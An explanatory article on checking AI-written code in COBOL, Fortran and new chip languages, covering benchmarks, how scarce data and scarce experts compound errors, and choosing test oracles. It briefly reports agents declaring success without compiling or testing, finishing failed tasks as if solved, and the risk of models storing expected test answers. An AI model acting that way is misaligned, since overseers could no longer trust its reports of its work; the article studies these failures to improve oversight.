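# Overseeing AI-written code where training data and human experts are both scarce

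## Why some AI-written code is hard to check

A coding agent is a language model that writes code, runs tools and tests, and revises its work in a loop. In a common programming language such as Python, automated tests and review by a colleague help catch the agent's mistakes before they reach the finished program. Both safeguards are weaker in a language with little public code and few experts. Models learn to program largely from public examples, so they make more mistakes in such a language, and the organisation that receives the code has few people who can spot them.

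Much important software fits this description, and its owners are already turning to AI. For example, the US Social Security Administration planned to use AI to help upgrade its decades-old code over about three years, at a cost of about $1 billion, according to an unnamed source in Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI’s Help* (2025).

### A bank, a new chip and a climate model

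COBOL, a business programming language from the late 1950s, supports more than 40% of online banking systems, according to an IBM figure in OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, but most of that code stays inside the companies that run it. For *COBOL-Coder*, Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) gathered code to train a COBOL model and had 40,829 distinct files from GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, after filtering. Many did not compile, meaning they could not be turned into runnable programs. Automated repairs left the team with 31,492 programs that compiled, or about 38.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). StarCoder2, a general code model, trained on at least 3.3 trillion tokens, about 86,000 times as many.

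The best official evidence on who can still read COBOL is the US Government Accountability Office's *Information Technology* (2025), which lists the 11 federal systems most in need of modernization. Both Treasury systems on the list, 51 and 59 years old, run on COBOL and assembly language, for which GAO found "a dwindling number of people available with the skills needed". Agencies have had trouble hiring such people and may have to pay a premium for them. GAO doesn't give a headcount, and a reliable one may not exist because US labor statistics group COBOL programmers with all other programmers, as Hypercubic's *cobol developer retirement rate vs training pipeline* points out. The average age of 58 that Hypercubic quotes for COBOL programmers dates from 2019.

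Industry surveys about mainframes, the large central computers on which much COBOL runs, are less alarming. Planet Mainframe's *Arcati 2026* (2026) found no evidence of widespread staffing disruption. About 39% of respondents reported skills gaps, but in areas such as security and integration. A survey by the IT services company Kyndryl, quoted in Planet Mainframe's *Mainframe Careers Are Changing, Not Disappearing*, found that 70% of organisations struggle to find people for modernization work, but that AI and cloud skills are harder to find than skills in legacy languages.

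The bank probably does have someone who can read its COBOL, but such people are few and have other work. The Arcati survey describes small teams in which nearly a third of respondents hold two or more technical roles, and experienced staff still make the high-impact decisions. Adding people is also slow. In Forrester's *Mainframe Application Development Maturity Model*, only 20% of 390 decision-makers could onboard a developer new to mainframes in under five weeks. A team that can handle the changes its own members write may not keep up with the volume a coding agent can produce.

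The opposite case is a chip released this year, whose programming language is too new for anyone outside the company to have learned. The chip is an accelerator, which is built for a narrow class of computation. Another example is a neural processing unit (NPU), which runs AI models. Each operation on an accelerator needs a kernel, a small program fitted closely to the chip's memory and arithmetic units. Models write good kernels for graphics chips, which *From Experience to Expertise* (2026) attributes to abundant public kernels, mature tools and well-documented techniques. A new accelerator has none of these. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026) describes work on an accelerator from the chip company FuriosaAI, which had a new programming language, almost no expert kernels to learn from, and software tools that changed during the work.

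At first, presumably only the vendor's engineers and a few early customers can judge a kernel for such a chip. Nobody publishes a count of them, but the shortage leads to delays. According to *AKG kernel Agent* (2025), kernel optimization for new chip designs often lags years behind the hardware's release.

Much of the code in climate models, by contrast, is open to anyone. For instance, the Community Earth System Model, which the US National Center for Atmospheric Research maintains, is open source and written mainly in Fortran. The American Meteorological Society's *AMS report on the impact of technology on the weather enterprise workforce* notes that scientists have used Fortran for weather, ocean and climate models for decades. Hou and Yang (2026), in *AI Agent for Reverse-Engineering Legacy Finite-Difference Code and Translating to Devito*, write that there are steadily fewer experienced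 Fortran developers and that computer science courses have largely stopped teaching the language.

In *An evaluation of risks associated with relying on Fortran*, Shipman and Randles (2023) assessed the risks of using Fortran for nuclear security codes at Los Alamos National Laboratory over the following 15 years. They judged it "very likely", meaning a chance of at least 80%, that the laboratory would be unable to staff Fortran projects with top-rate computer scientists. For physicists and computational scientists, they put the chance at about even. On one large US job site, they found 1,299 advertisements that mentioned Fortran, against 47,919 for C++ and 128,745 for Python. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025*, only 1.3% of respondents wanted to work in Fortran in the coming year and 1.4% in COBOL, against 39.3% for Python.

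Shipman and Randles add that an experienced programmer can learn Fortran without much trouble, but that learning the structure of one of the laboratory's large applications takes many months, sometimes years. Two of their reviewers were less optimistic about the language. One had found that staff seldom learn it deeply, because they do not expect to stay in that area long enough to make the effort worthwhile. The application is likely to be the larger obstacle for a climate model too, since a code reviewer needs to understand the physics and the numerical methods as well as the syntax. The National Research Council's *A National Strategy for Advancing Climate Modeling* (2012) had already found that staffing had generally not kept pace with the growing complexity of the models.

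### How agents write code and how people check it

A coding agent starts from an instruction, such as "correct this payroll deduction." It looks through the relevant files, drafts a change, compiles the program and runs it or its tests. The agent feeds any error message back to the model, which revises the draft. This cycle repeats until no errors appear or the agent reaches a limit on time or cost.

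This loop can't help with errors that leave no visible sign. *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) tested agents on programming tasks in old languages. Agents did best at fixing bugs in Java, where a failing program usually reports what went wrong and where. They did worst at fixing bugs in COBOL, where a mistake in the declared size of a number can produce code that compiles, runs and prints a believable result. In one payroll task, an agent computed a health deduction of $275 instead of $125, which made the dependent totals wrong too. Yet 24 of the 29 tests passed, and nothing the agent could observe pointed to a fault. In 97% of failed attempts, the agent finished as if it had solved the task. The benchmark comes from Factory, a company that sells a coding agent, and covers models from early 2026. OpenAI's newer models are stronger in COBOL and Fortran, so such mistakes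 should be rarer now.

A low-resource language is one with little public code for models to learn from, such as COBOL, Fortran or Racket. A no-resource language is almost absent from a model's training data, usually because it is new or internal to one company. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, counted public GitHub repositories (project folders) in July 2025 and found 21.5 million for Python, 22,200 for Racket and 400 for MoonBit, a recent language for cloud computing. The labels are rough, since researchers also class R, with 981,000 repositories, as low-resource. A language can also move from one class to another. Only seven MoonBit repositories existed before March 2024, the latest known training cutoff among the models in that study, so a model trained today has more MoonBit code to learn from.

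Most organisations rely on code review, whatever the programming language. A second person reads a proposed change, checks whether it does what its author intended and whether it breaks anything else, and accepts it or sends it back. Review can catch mistakes that tests miss, such as violations of a rule that nobody thought to test, but only if the reviewer knows the rule.

Tests and reviews both need an oracle, which is whatever decides whether a program's output is right. It may be a person, a specification (a statement of what the code must do, separate from the code itself), another program or a known law. Testers usually assume they have an oracle. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) calls a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if working out the right output is possible in principle but too difficult in practice. One of its examples is a program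 that people write to find an answer they do not have. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveyed later research and concluded that automating the oracle had received less attention than other parts of testing and remained less well solved. Without an automatic oracle, a person has to judge the output.

A climate model comes close to Weyuker's example, because nobody can look up the correct temperature of a simulated future decade. The bank's program has a correct balance to compute, but the rules that determine it may survive only in the old program, a situation Tchourakov and colleagues describe as common in legacy code. The kernel's correct output is easier to determine, because an operation such as matrix multiplication has an exact mathematical definition.

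### How the two shortages compound

A false pass occurs when a check accepts wrong code. Scarce training data makes false passes more likely because more wrong changes reach the check. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* reports that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, solved 92% of kernel tasks in CUDA and 14% in Ascend C within four attempts. CUDA is the usual language for Nvidia's chips, while Ascend C is an NPU language with little public code.

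When experts are scarce, more of those changes pass review. A reviewer who is not fluent in a language can still see whether code is tidy and compiles, but an agent's wrong code often does both. Experience with human programmers may also be a poor guide to where an agent's mistakes are. *COBOLAssist* (2026) found that compilation errors in model-written COBOL follow different patterns from those that people make. The compiler catches these errors, but if the errors it cannot catch also differ from people's, even a competent reviewer will sometimes look in the wrong place.

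Better tests would help, but writing them requires the same knowledge that is missing. Giagnorio and colleagues asked ChatGPT to translate existing test suites into MoonBit and Gleam, another recent language, and the drafts needed major fixes because the model did not know the languages. The researchers could make those fixes only because they had chosen languages with enough documentation to learn from. Gleam's creator also checked a sample of 50 tasks. A company with an undocumented internal language would have neither kind of help. Older programs often lack tests altogether. *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents*, by the French AI company Mistral, describes a 40,000-line Fortran simulator at a European energy operator that had no test suite and no central documentation. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Lingamneni, 2026) lists missing test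 data and hard-to-check corner cases as common obstacles to moving COBOL programs into Java.

When human experts are scarce, another model can check AI-written code, but it may overlook errors if its knowledge has similar gaps to those of the model that wrote the code. Dau and colleagues used models for both writing and checking when they built their training data. GPT-4o translated Java programs into COBOL and repaired the ones that did not compile, and a language model then scored whether each translation still did the same job. The scoring removed about a fifth of 279,536 pairs that had already compiled, which suggests that compiling is weak evidence that a translation is correct. The gaps in a model's knowledge can be large, since GPT-4o itself solved only 16.4% of the tasks on a standard COBOL test at the first attempt.

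The hypothetical figures below show how the two shortages interact. They assume that review never rejects a correct change, and each row starts from 1,000 proposed changes.

| Situation | Wrong changes proposed | Share of wrong changes caught | Wrong changes accepted | All changes accepted | Share of accepted changes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar language, expert reviewer | 50 (5%) | 80% | 10 | 960 | about 1% |
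| Weaker model only | 300 (30%) | 80% | 60 | 760 | about 8% |
| Weaker reviewer only | 50 (5%) | 30% | 35 | 985 | about 4% |
| Weaker model and weaker reviewer | 300 (30%) | 30% | 210 | 910 | about 23% |

The model in the last row makes six times as many mistakes as the one in the first, and the reviewer misses 3.5 times as large a share of them, so 21 times as many wrong changes get through. To bring the last row back to 1% without improving the model, the checks would have to catch about 97.5% of the wrong changes, or all but seven of the 300. Real reviewers also reject some correct changes, which slightly raises the share of accepted changes that are wrong. In the table, the reviewer is equally likely to catch any mistake. In practice, an undocumented rule may cause the model to make a mistake and the reviewer to miss it, so a reviewer who does well on ordinary errors may do much worse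 on the ones a model makes.

Scalable oversight means supervising work that the supervisor cannot fully judge. AI safety researchers study it because they expect AI systems to do more and more of this work. A bank manager who doesn't know COBOL and has only an hour a week of a specialist's time already faces this problem when approving an agent's change to a COBOL program. But a few people can still tell whether the code is right, which would not be true if the AI system surpassed every human expert. The bank can pay one of them to examine a sample of accepted changes and count how many are wrong.

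## Measuring how well a model writes a rare language

The error rates in the table above are hypothetical. Researchers measure real ones with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks that come with tests. The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks on which a model's first attempt passes all the tests. Published scores for rare and legacy languages range from 0% to almost 98%. Much of that range is due to newer models scoring higher, but the benchmarks also differ in task difficulty and in what counts as a pass.

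### From Python exercises to rare languages

An early benchmark, MultiPL-E, translated two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, into 18 programming languages, and later 24. Each exercise describes one function for the model to write. Because the problems are the same in every language, a model that scores lower in Racket than in Python must be having trouble with Racket.

Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues looked for a way to close that gap in *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs* (2023). Developers often improve a model by having it write example programs and then training it on them. This failed for low-resource languages, because the programs were often wrong or badly written. The team's alternative, MultiPL-T, did part of the checking in a language that the model knew well:

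1. A model writes tests for an existing function in a common language. The researchers run the tests and discard any that fail, along with functions whose tests exercise too little of the code.
2. The model translates the function into the rare language, often incorrectly.
3. An ordinary conversion program, with no language model involved, translates the tests.
4. Only functions that pass the translated tests go into the training data.

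The weak point is the first step. If the model's tests miss a mistake, the faulty translation becomes a training example.

COBOL got less attention. As late as March 2024, Gordon-Hall wrote in *Evaluating LLMs on COBOL* that little was known about how well models handled such languages.

### Languages with almost no public code

In a 2026 paper, Giagnorio and colleagues compared how well models write nine programming languages. They tested older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Coder and Qwen 3. They translated all 227 tasks in their hardest benchmark, McEval-Hard, into each language. Pass@1 was about 59–89% in Python and Java, 27–84% in five low-resource languages, and 0–1% in the two no-resource languages, Gleam and MoonBit.

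The first two ranges overlap, so the best result in a low-resource language beat the worst one in Python or Java. Results collapsed only in languages the models had barely seen, such as Gleam, which had only 560 public repositories in March 2024. Gleam and MoonBit share much of their grammar and many of their concepts with mainstream languages, so the cause was probably a lack of examples rather than the difficulty of the languages. Similar names can even mislead a model. MoonBit's Array corresponds to Python's list, and its FixedArray to Python's array.

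Newer models will have been trained on more code in both languages. But a company's internal code stays private, so newer models will write its internal language better only because of their greater general ability.

The team then tried to teach the models the two languages in four ways. Two change only the prompt. Few-shot prompting puts solved examples before the task, while retrieval-augmented generation looks up and adds relevant passages from the language's documentation. The other two change the model. Fine-tuning trains a finished assistant on worked examples, while further pre-training trains a model on raw code in the new language, as its developer first did with other languages. Further pre-training worked best and brought pass@1 on McEval-Hard to about 15%. It needed little material, since the researchers had found usable code in only 2,159 Gleam repositories and 262 MoonBit ones.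 They left out older files because both languages were changing quickly, and a model that learns outdated syntax writes code that no longer compiles.

Further pre-training has a drawback. It can damage an assistant's ability to follow instructions, so the researchers applied it to the base model, the version that exists before a developer trains it to follow instructions. They then restored that ability with arithmetic on the models' weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour:

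new model = base model after further pre-training + (original assistant − original base model)

The term in brackets is the change that instruction training made to each weight. It can be added to the retrained model because all three models have the same structure. The resulting model passed more than 25% of the tasks in McEval-Hard without repeating the instruction training. That score is near the bottom of the range for low-resource languages. The method only works on models whose weights a company can download, which rules out the strongest commercial ones.

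Other remedies let the model learn by running code. In reinforcement learning, the model writes programs, and training rewards those that print the right output. The same exercises work for any language with a compiler or an interpreter (a program that runs code directly). According to ITPro's *‘AI tools are now able to transcend their initial training’*, researchers at the University of Southern California also got OpenAI's GPT-5 to improve its own skills in Idris, an obscure language with little available data.

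### Languages designed to be awkward

Documentation and feedback helped much less in *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026). The benchmark has 80 problems, each solvable in any of five esoteric languages, which people invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like the dialogue of a play. A solution counts only if its output matches the expected output byte for byte on all six tests.

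The five models included GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from early 2026. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than nine (11.2%), even with the full documentation in the prompt. Three solved examples raised scores by 0.8 percentage points on average. Up to five rounds of feedback from the interpreter gave the best result. In Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 solved two problems with the documentation alone, seven with examples and nine with feedback.

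One objection is that these languages are hard for anyone. Sharma and Chopra accept that the benchmark is hard by construction, because the languages are rare and their syntax is exotic. Their counts suggest that rarity isn't the main reason. Befunge-98 has 86 tagged repositories on GitHub and Brainfuck has 2,028, yet the best score was higher in Befunge-98 (11.2%) than in Brainfuck (6.2%). Whitespace has 125 repositories, more than Befunge-98, but no model solved any problem in it.

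The results are therefore weak evidence about a company language that looks like Java. Sharma and Chopra cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which examples in the prompt raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. A model's accuracy in an internal language probably depends as much on how closely the language resembles a common one as on how much code is available.

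The models in EsoLang-Bench also had no tools of their own. A coding agent could write a Python program that generates the Brainfuck, which would raise its score without making it better at writing Brainfuck directly. This approach may be acceptable for a real project if the organisation keeps the Python program and has someone review it.

### Old business languages

COBOL has manuals, compilers and some public code, so models can write it. Establishing whether their programs work correctly is harder, as Tchourakov and colleagues found with Legacy-Bench in April 2026. The benchmark has hundreds of tasks, 46% of them in COBOL and 32% in Java 7, an old version. In each task, an agent fixes a fault, writes new code or translates a program into another language, and the result must pass tests the agent can't see.

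The 12 combinations of model and agent solved between 16.9% and 42.5% of the tasks, although the same models scored above 70% on two benchmarks of modern programming work. Of the 44 tasks that no model solved, 31 were in COBOL. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest score both overall and in COBOL, where it solved 34.8% of the tasks. A good score in one language did not reliably predict a good score in another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched GPT-5.3-Codex in Java 7, at 54.2%, but solved only 18.1% of the COBOL tasks.

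Agents succeeded at fixing faults about twice as often as at writing new code, and at writing new code about twice as often as at migration. Tchourakov and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of a migration depends on the language an agent has to write, not the one it has to read. The Fortran results fit this conclusion, since agents moved Fortran into C++ far more successfully than they wrote new Fortran. But agents rarely succeeded in moving COBOL into C++, so the source program must matter too. The paper also reports near-zero success at both fixing bugs and writing new code in COBOL, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.3-Codex's 34.8%.

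The payroll task described earlier shows why an agent doesn't catch such errors with its own tests. To notice the wrong deduction, the agent would have needed the correct figure from another source, such as an old payslip. A test it wrote from the same misreading would expect the same wrong figure and pass. The five tests that failed could have exposed the error, but the agent never saw them.

The agent also often left out cases or produced output in slightly the wrong format. One program handled only five of the seven special character codes it needed to. In others, a missing line break or a field one byte too short would have made the next program in the chain reject the file. People reading the code could easily miss such faults, but an exact comparison with known output finds them at once.

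Legacy-Bench may overstate agents' ability, because it runs COBOL on ordinary computers and only approximates the mainframe's databases and job control. It also gave each agent a single try. Factory, which built the benchmark, reports that its own agent outperformed the model makers' agents. Part of that advantage came from requiring Factory's agent to compile and test its code before submitting. On three tasks, Google's agent declared success without doing either.

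A low score on such tasks could mean that the agent misunderstood the old program or that it wrote the new code badly. *LegacyCodeBench* (Nikita and Thiyagarajan M, 2026) tests understanding separately. A model documents a COBOL program, then the benchmark's software picks out the documentation's claims about what the program does and checks them by running the program. A bank could use the same method to find out whether a model understands its code before letting the model change any of it.

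### The results of October 2026

Six months after Legacy-Bench, OpenAI published much higher scores for older languages. Miranda (2026), in *ChatGPT ya programa en COBOL*, reports that OpenAI had trained its models specifically to write these languages and to move code from them to other languages. OpenAI built two evaluations to measure the effect.

In the first, MultiLangBench, a model builds a database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages. The engine has to be compatible with SQLite, a small, widely used database. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 26.8% and the newer GPT-6 Astra averaged 87.4%. The score rose from 10.9% to 72.1% in COBOL and from 21.4% to 83.5% in Fortran, and GPT-6 Astra reached almost 90% in Visual Basic.

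*OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra* (Daws, 2026) makes clear that 87.4% is the average share of tests passed, so these are not pass@1 scores. The faulty payroll program passed 24 of 29 tests, so it would score 83% on this measure but count as a failure under pass@1. The COBOL engine failed more than a quarter of its tests, so 72.1% is not the chance that a given COBOL change is right. The task also differs from most COBOL work because SQLite's behaviour is public and well documented, unlike that of a bank's old program, and a model has probably seen SQLite's source code.

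The second evaluation is closer to what a bank might want. A model translates a COBOL application into C++, Java, Kotlin, Python or Rust, and succeeds only if the new program's output matches byte for byte on every hidden test. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 86.6% of cases at a low reasoning effort and in 97.9% when OpenAI let it reason for longer, so a score means little without the reasoning setting. The result is good evidence that the model can read COBOL, but it doesn't show how well the model writes COBOL or any other rare language, because all five target languages are common.

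*Code Migration* (2026), from the outside company Vals AI, compares how well models move 30 open-source command-line programs between five modern languages and 10 COBOL programs into Java. The score is again the share of tests passed, and the tests are hidden from the models. On October 29, 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 69.8%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 68.2% and GPT-6 Astra with 67.7%.

Vals AI doesn't give a separate COBOL score, but one can be calculated from its other figures. The 40 programs count equally, so the command-line score has a weight of three quarters in the overall score and the COBOL score has a weight of one quarter. The COBOL score is therefore four times the overall score minus three times the command-line score. For GPT-6.1 Sol, this is 4 × 65.12 − 3 × 63.5, or about 70%.

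| Model | MultiLangBench, average of 20 languages | MultiLangBench, COBOL | OpenAI's COBOL migration test | Vals AI, command-line programs | Vals AI, COBOL to Java (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.8% | 10.9% | – | 47.2% | about 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 72.1% | – | 67.5% | about 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | – | 86.6–97.9% | 63.5% | about 70% |
| What the score counts | Tests passed | Tests passed | Programs that pass every test | Tests passed | Tests passed |

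In the last column, oddly, GPT-5.6 Sol does as well as its successors, and so does the older GPT-5.5, which scored only 36.9% on the command-line programs. None of the 79 models scores above about 70%, and many of the rest score close to 60%. This pattern would arise if a model usually passed either nearly all of a COBOL program's tests or none of them, and if every model failed the same three of the ten programs. When such different models stop at the same score, the most likely cause is a problem with those programs or their tests. Vals AI has since replaced this version of the benchmark with one that has revised test suites.

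The command-line results are more informative, and they show that the models' ranking depends on how a pass is defined. GPT-6 Astra passed at least half of the tests in 89 of the 120 migrations but didn't fully reproduce any program. Claude Fable 5 had a lower average, 60.1%, but was the only model to pass every test in any migration, which it did in six. Someone who needs an exact replacement would therefore rank it above GPT-6 Astra.

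The gap between OpenAI's 97.9% and Vals AI's single-digit rate of complete reproduction probably comes more from different programs and tests than from different judgements of the models. Vals AI runs roughly 100 to 400 tests on each command-line migration, so a model has many chances to fail. Models also did well on the seven COBOL programs that seem to have been feasible. Some of those models date from the time of Legacy-Bench, where migrating COBOL rarely worked. A bank's own programs could resemble either set, so it needs to run its own test.

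### Measuring a model on one's own language

A team can build a useful benchmark from about 50 tasks. The easiest to get are public exercises translated into the rare language, which test whether a model knows the language. The team can also use past changes to its own code, where the correct results are known, to test whether the model can make the kinds of changes the team needs. The team needs to score the two kinds of task separately, because a model can do well on short exercises and still fail on a payroll program.

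Translating an exercise takes some care. Giagnorio and colleagues dropped 6 of 161 HumanEval tasks and 27 of 399 MBPP tasks because they made sense only in Python. They also had to rewrite the descriptions, since a word like "array" means different things in different languages. A model can produce a first draft, but someone who knows the language has to correct it, as Giagnorio and colleagues did with ChatGPT's drafts. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) translated all 248 tasks in *CangjieBench* by hand for Cangjie, another low-resource language.

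The tests themselves also need checking. Each task should have a reference solution that passes every test, and an expert should read at least a sample of the tasks. Gleam's creator found no major problems in the sample of 50 mentioned earlier, but by the method explained below, up to about 7% of the tasks could still have them. Any task that every model fails is worth rechecking, as the Vals AI results suggest.

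The model must never see the tests, because it could then fit its code to them, for instance by storing the expected answers. Vals AI runs models without internet access and has a separate program inspect each submission. A submission scores zero if it contains stored answers, copies reference files, merely calls the original program or is written in the wrong language. A team should also keep its tasks off public sites, where they could end up in the next model's training data.

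The conditions should match those of real use: the same agent, documentation, compiler and reasoning effort. A model's answers vary from run to run, so the team should run each task several times and average the results to estimate pass@1. Some benchmarks instead report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If c out of n attempts at a task passed, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

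where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that passes in two attempts out of eight has a pass@1 of 25% but a pass@4 of 79%. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the four attempts is right. In daily work the hidden tests are not there to do that, so a team without experts should go by pass@1.

A small benchmark leaves a wide margin of error. Suppose that a model passes 45 of 50 tasks on a single run. The observed rate is 90%, but another 50 tasks of the same kind would give a somewhat different result. Wilson's formula gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

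(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For p = 0.9 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The model might fail anywhere from one task in 25 to one in five, and its code would need much more review at the higher failure rate. Even if it passed all 50 tasks, the lower limit would be about 93%. With 360 passes out of 400, the interval narrows to about 87–93%.

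Repeated runs don't replace additional tasks. Four runs of the same 50 tasks produce 200 results, and if 180 of them pass, the formula gives an interval of 85–93%. That is too narrow if the model keeps failing the same tasks, as it tends to when it lacks some knowledge they require. In the extreme case, where each task always passes or always fails, the extra runs add no information and the interval is still 79–96%. It is safer to average the runs for each task and treat the number of tasks as the sample size.

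The same caution applies when a new model comes out. If the old model passed 40 of the 50 tasks and the new one passes 45, the new one is not yet clearly better. The team should look only at the tasks on which the two differ. At best, the new model passes every task the old one passed and five more. But if two equally good models differed on five tasks, one of them would win all five about one time in 16.

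The interval is also calculated as if every program that passed were correct. An expert with a day to spare could check this by reading all 45. If three turned out to be wrong, the true count would be 42 out of 50, and the interval would drop to about 71–92%.

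## Choosing what to check the code against

A team has to choose its oracle, the source of right answers it will check the code against, before it writes any checks. Every oracle misses some faults. Some also require an expert for each change to the code, while others require one only at the start.

### Five sources of truth

| Source of truth | Main cost | Expertise it needs | Faults that go unnoticed |
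|---|---|---|---|
| A working old program | Keeping it running with realistic data | Someone who can run it, but not necessarily read it | Mistakes that the old program also makes; behaviour that no test input triggers |
| A simple, slow version in a familiar language | Hours to weeks of programming | A Python programmer and someone who knows the task | Misunderstandings common to both versions; failures that occur only at full size or speed |
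| A written specification | Writing it, or bringing an old one up to date | Someone who knows the rules | Anything the specification omits or gets wrong |
| A law or relation the output must obey | Little, once someone has found one | Someone who knows the mathematics, physics or business | Wrong answers that still obey it |
| A person's judgement | The person's time, again at every change | The scarce expert, or an experienced user of the output | Believable errors; cases nobody looks at |

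An old program gives an exact answer for any input it accepts, and the person running it doesn't need to read COBOL. But its answers show what the system does, which may differ from what it should do. Characterization tests record a program's existing behaviour, which, as *Managing the Stochastic* (2025) points out, may include bugs. Those bugs aren't a problem if the new program only has to produce identical output. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which ones to keep.

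A simple version leaves out whatever makes the real code fast and hard to read, such as memory management, so someone who can't read Ascend C can often follow ten lines of Python. Whoever writes it has to work from the task itself, because a Python translation of the agent's code would repeat the agent's mistakes.

*The Specification Spectrum* describes specifications of increasing precision, from single examples, through general properties and restrictions on data types, to complete mathematical specifications. For a messy real application, a complete mathematical specification is often harder to write than the program. Ordinary prose is easier to write but leaves gaps. A test written from a specification can fail when the code is not at fault. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) separates failures caused by misreading the specification from those that occur because the specification omits the behavior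 being tested, is ambiguous, or conflicts with the reference program.

Laws and relations are easy to test on thousands of random inputs. *The Specification Spectrum* gives the example of testing a sorting function by checking that no item in the result is larger than the next one. A function that always returned an empty list would pass this test, but it would fail a second test that the result contains exactly the same items as the input. Together, these two properties fully define the right answer, but few real programs have properties that do so. Some useful properties are metamorphic relations, which link the outputs for two related inputs, so a team can test them without knowing the right answer for either input.

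Where ordinary tests don't apply, human judgement may be the main thing to check code against. BMW's financial services arm describes its products in an internal language, and a generator turns those files into Java and TypeScript. The files don't run by themselves, so unit tests often have nothing to execute. In *Leveraging LLMs for Multi-File DSL Code Generation*, Chand, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) therefore checked whether the existing generator accepted the model's files and asked senior developers for their opinion. The generator can reject a malformed file, but it could accept a well-formed file that puts a loan in the wrong category.

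### Four questions and three tasks

A team can find its sources by asking four questions:

1. Is there an old program that does the same job and still runs?
2. Can someone restate the task in Python or another familiar language?
3. Does a standard, contract or manual settle what the output should be?
4. Does anyone know a property that every right output must have?

If the answer to every question is no, the code can only be checked against a person's judgement. The remaining questions are still useful after a yes, because a second source can expose faults that the first one misses. *HarnessPro* (2026) gives a testing agent a similar order of preference: a public reference, a known answer, a necessary property or a metamorphic relation. Its instructions also rule out weak evidence, such as the fact that an output file exists or that a value falls in a plausible range.

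Suppose a bank wants an agent to rewrite a COBOL program that calculates interest on deposits. The old program still runs, so it can supply the expected outputs. A Python programmer can also restate the calculation from the account terms, which helps show whether the old program is right. On $10,000 at 5% for 30 days, the interest is $41.10 if the bank counts 365 days in a year and $41.67 if it counts 360. COBOL drops surplus decimals unless the programmer asks for rounding, so the old program might pay $41.66 instead of $41.67. Someone in the accounts department, who needn't know any COBOL, can decide whether the customer is owed the extra cent. Tests can also check that, at a single rate, doubling the balance doubles the interest to within a cent.

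A matrix kernel for a new chip has no predecessor on that chip, but matrix multiplication has an exact definition:

c(i, j) = a(i, 1) × b(1, j) + a(i, 2) × b(2, j) + … + a(i, n) × b(n, j)

In matrix multiplication, each entry of the result combines one row of the first matrix with one column of the second. In Python this takes three nested loops, which any programmer can check. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications, which would take hours in plain Python, so the team can check the kernel against the loops for small matrices and against an established library for large ones. The team still needs the chip's documentation, which specifies how the chip stores and rounds numbers, and therefore how far a correct result may differ from the reference. None of these sources shows whether the kernel is fast enough.

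The hardest of the three tasks is a new turbulence model, which estimates the effect of eddies too small for a simulation to represent. The team has no old program or standard to check it against. A small Python version can show whether the Fortran code follows the model's equations, but if the equations are wrong, both versions will be wrong. The team can also check known properties, such as that the energy of the turbulent motion can't be negative and that rotating the whole problem should only rotate the answer. But a model could pass both checks and still predict the wrong drag on a wing, so the team also needs measurements from experiments and a specialist to judge whether they match the situation the model is for.

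### Recovering the rules from old code

The bank's old program may contain rules that nobody documented. *AgentModernize* (Ahmed and Galib, 2026) describes a translated telecoms program that compiled but had lost a 15-year-old exemption for suspended accounts. A team can recover such rules from recordings, interviews and the code itself.

Recording is the most mechanical method. The team saves real inputs with the outputs the old program produced, including some from unusual periods such as the end of the tax year. These recordings capture only the rules that the data triggered. A coverage tool lists the lines of code that ran, so the team can look for the remaining rules in the lines that didn't. According to *Managing the Stochastic*, code that is hard to test this way is often dead, handles errors that can't occur, or depends on timing, and a person has to examine it.

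Interviews can establish why a rule exists and whether anyone still needs it, which the code and recordings may not show. The remaining experts have little time, so the team should bring them specific questions, such as why a branch never ran or why an output looks odd. Experts who are asked only how the program works in general are likely to forget rare exemptions.

A model can also draft the rules from the code. Ahmed and Galib's system describes each rule in plain English, with its source lines and a confidence level. It separates rules written explicitly in the code from those only implied, for instance by a default value. The researchers tested it on eight invented programs of 195 to 310 lines, with 106 known rules. It recovered 92.3% of them, and 90.2% of the rules it listed were right. The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, so current ones should do better, but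 real programs are also far larger. Missing rules are more dangerous than wrong ones, because nothing on the list prompts anyone to look for them. Recordings may reveal some of the missing rules.

The draft is useful mainly because people can check it. In the same experiments, stronger models wrote better code from a single prompt than through the system's list of rules.

Someone who uses the program but can't read it can confirm a rule if the team turns it into a case. One of the invented programs blocks orders from suspended accounts unless the order is to disconnect the service. The team can ask a customer service manager whether the system should accept a disconnection request from a suspended customer, and run the same case through the old program:

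- If the program behaves as the rule predicts and the manager approves, the rule joins the specification and the case becomes a test.
- If the program behaves differently, the model misread the code.
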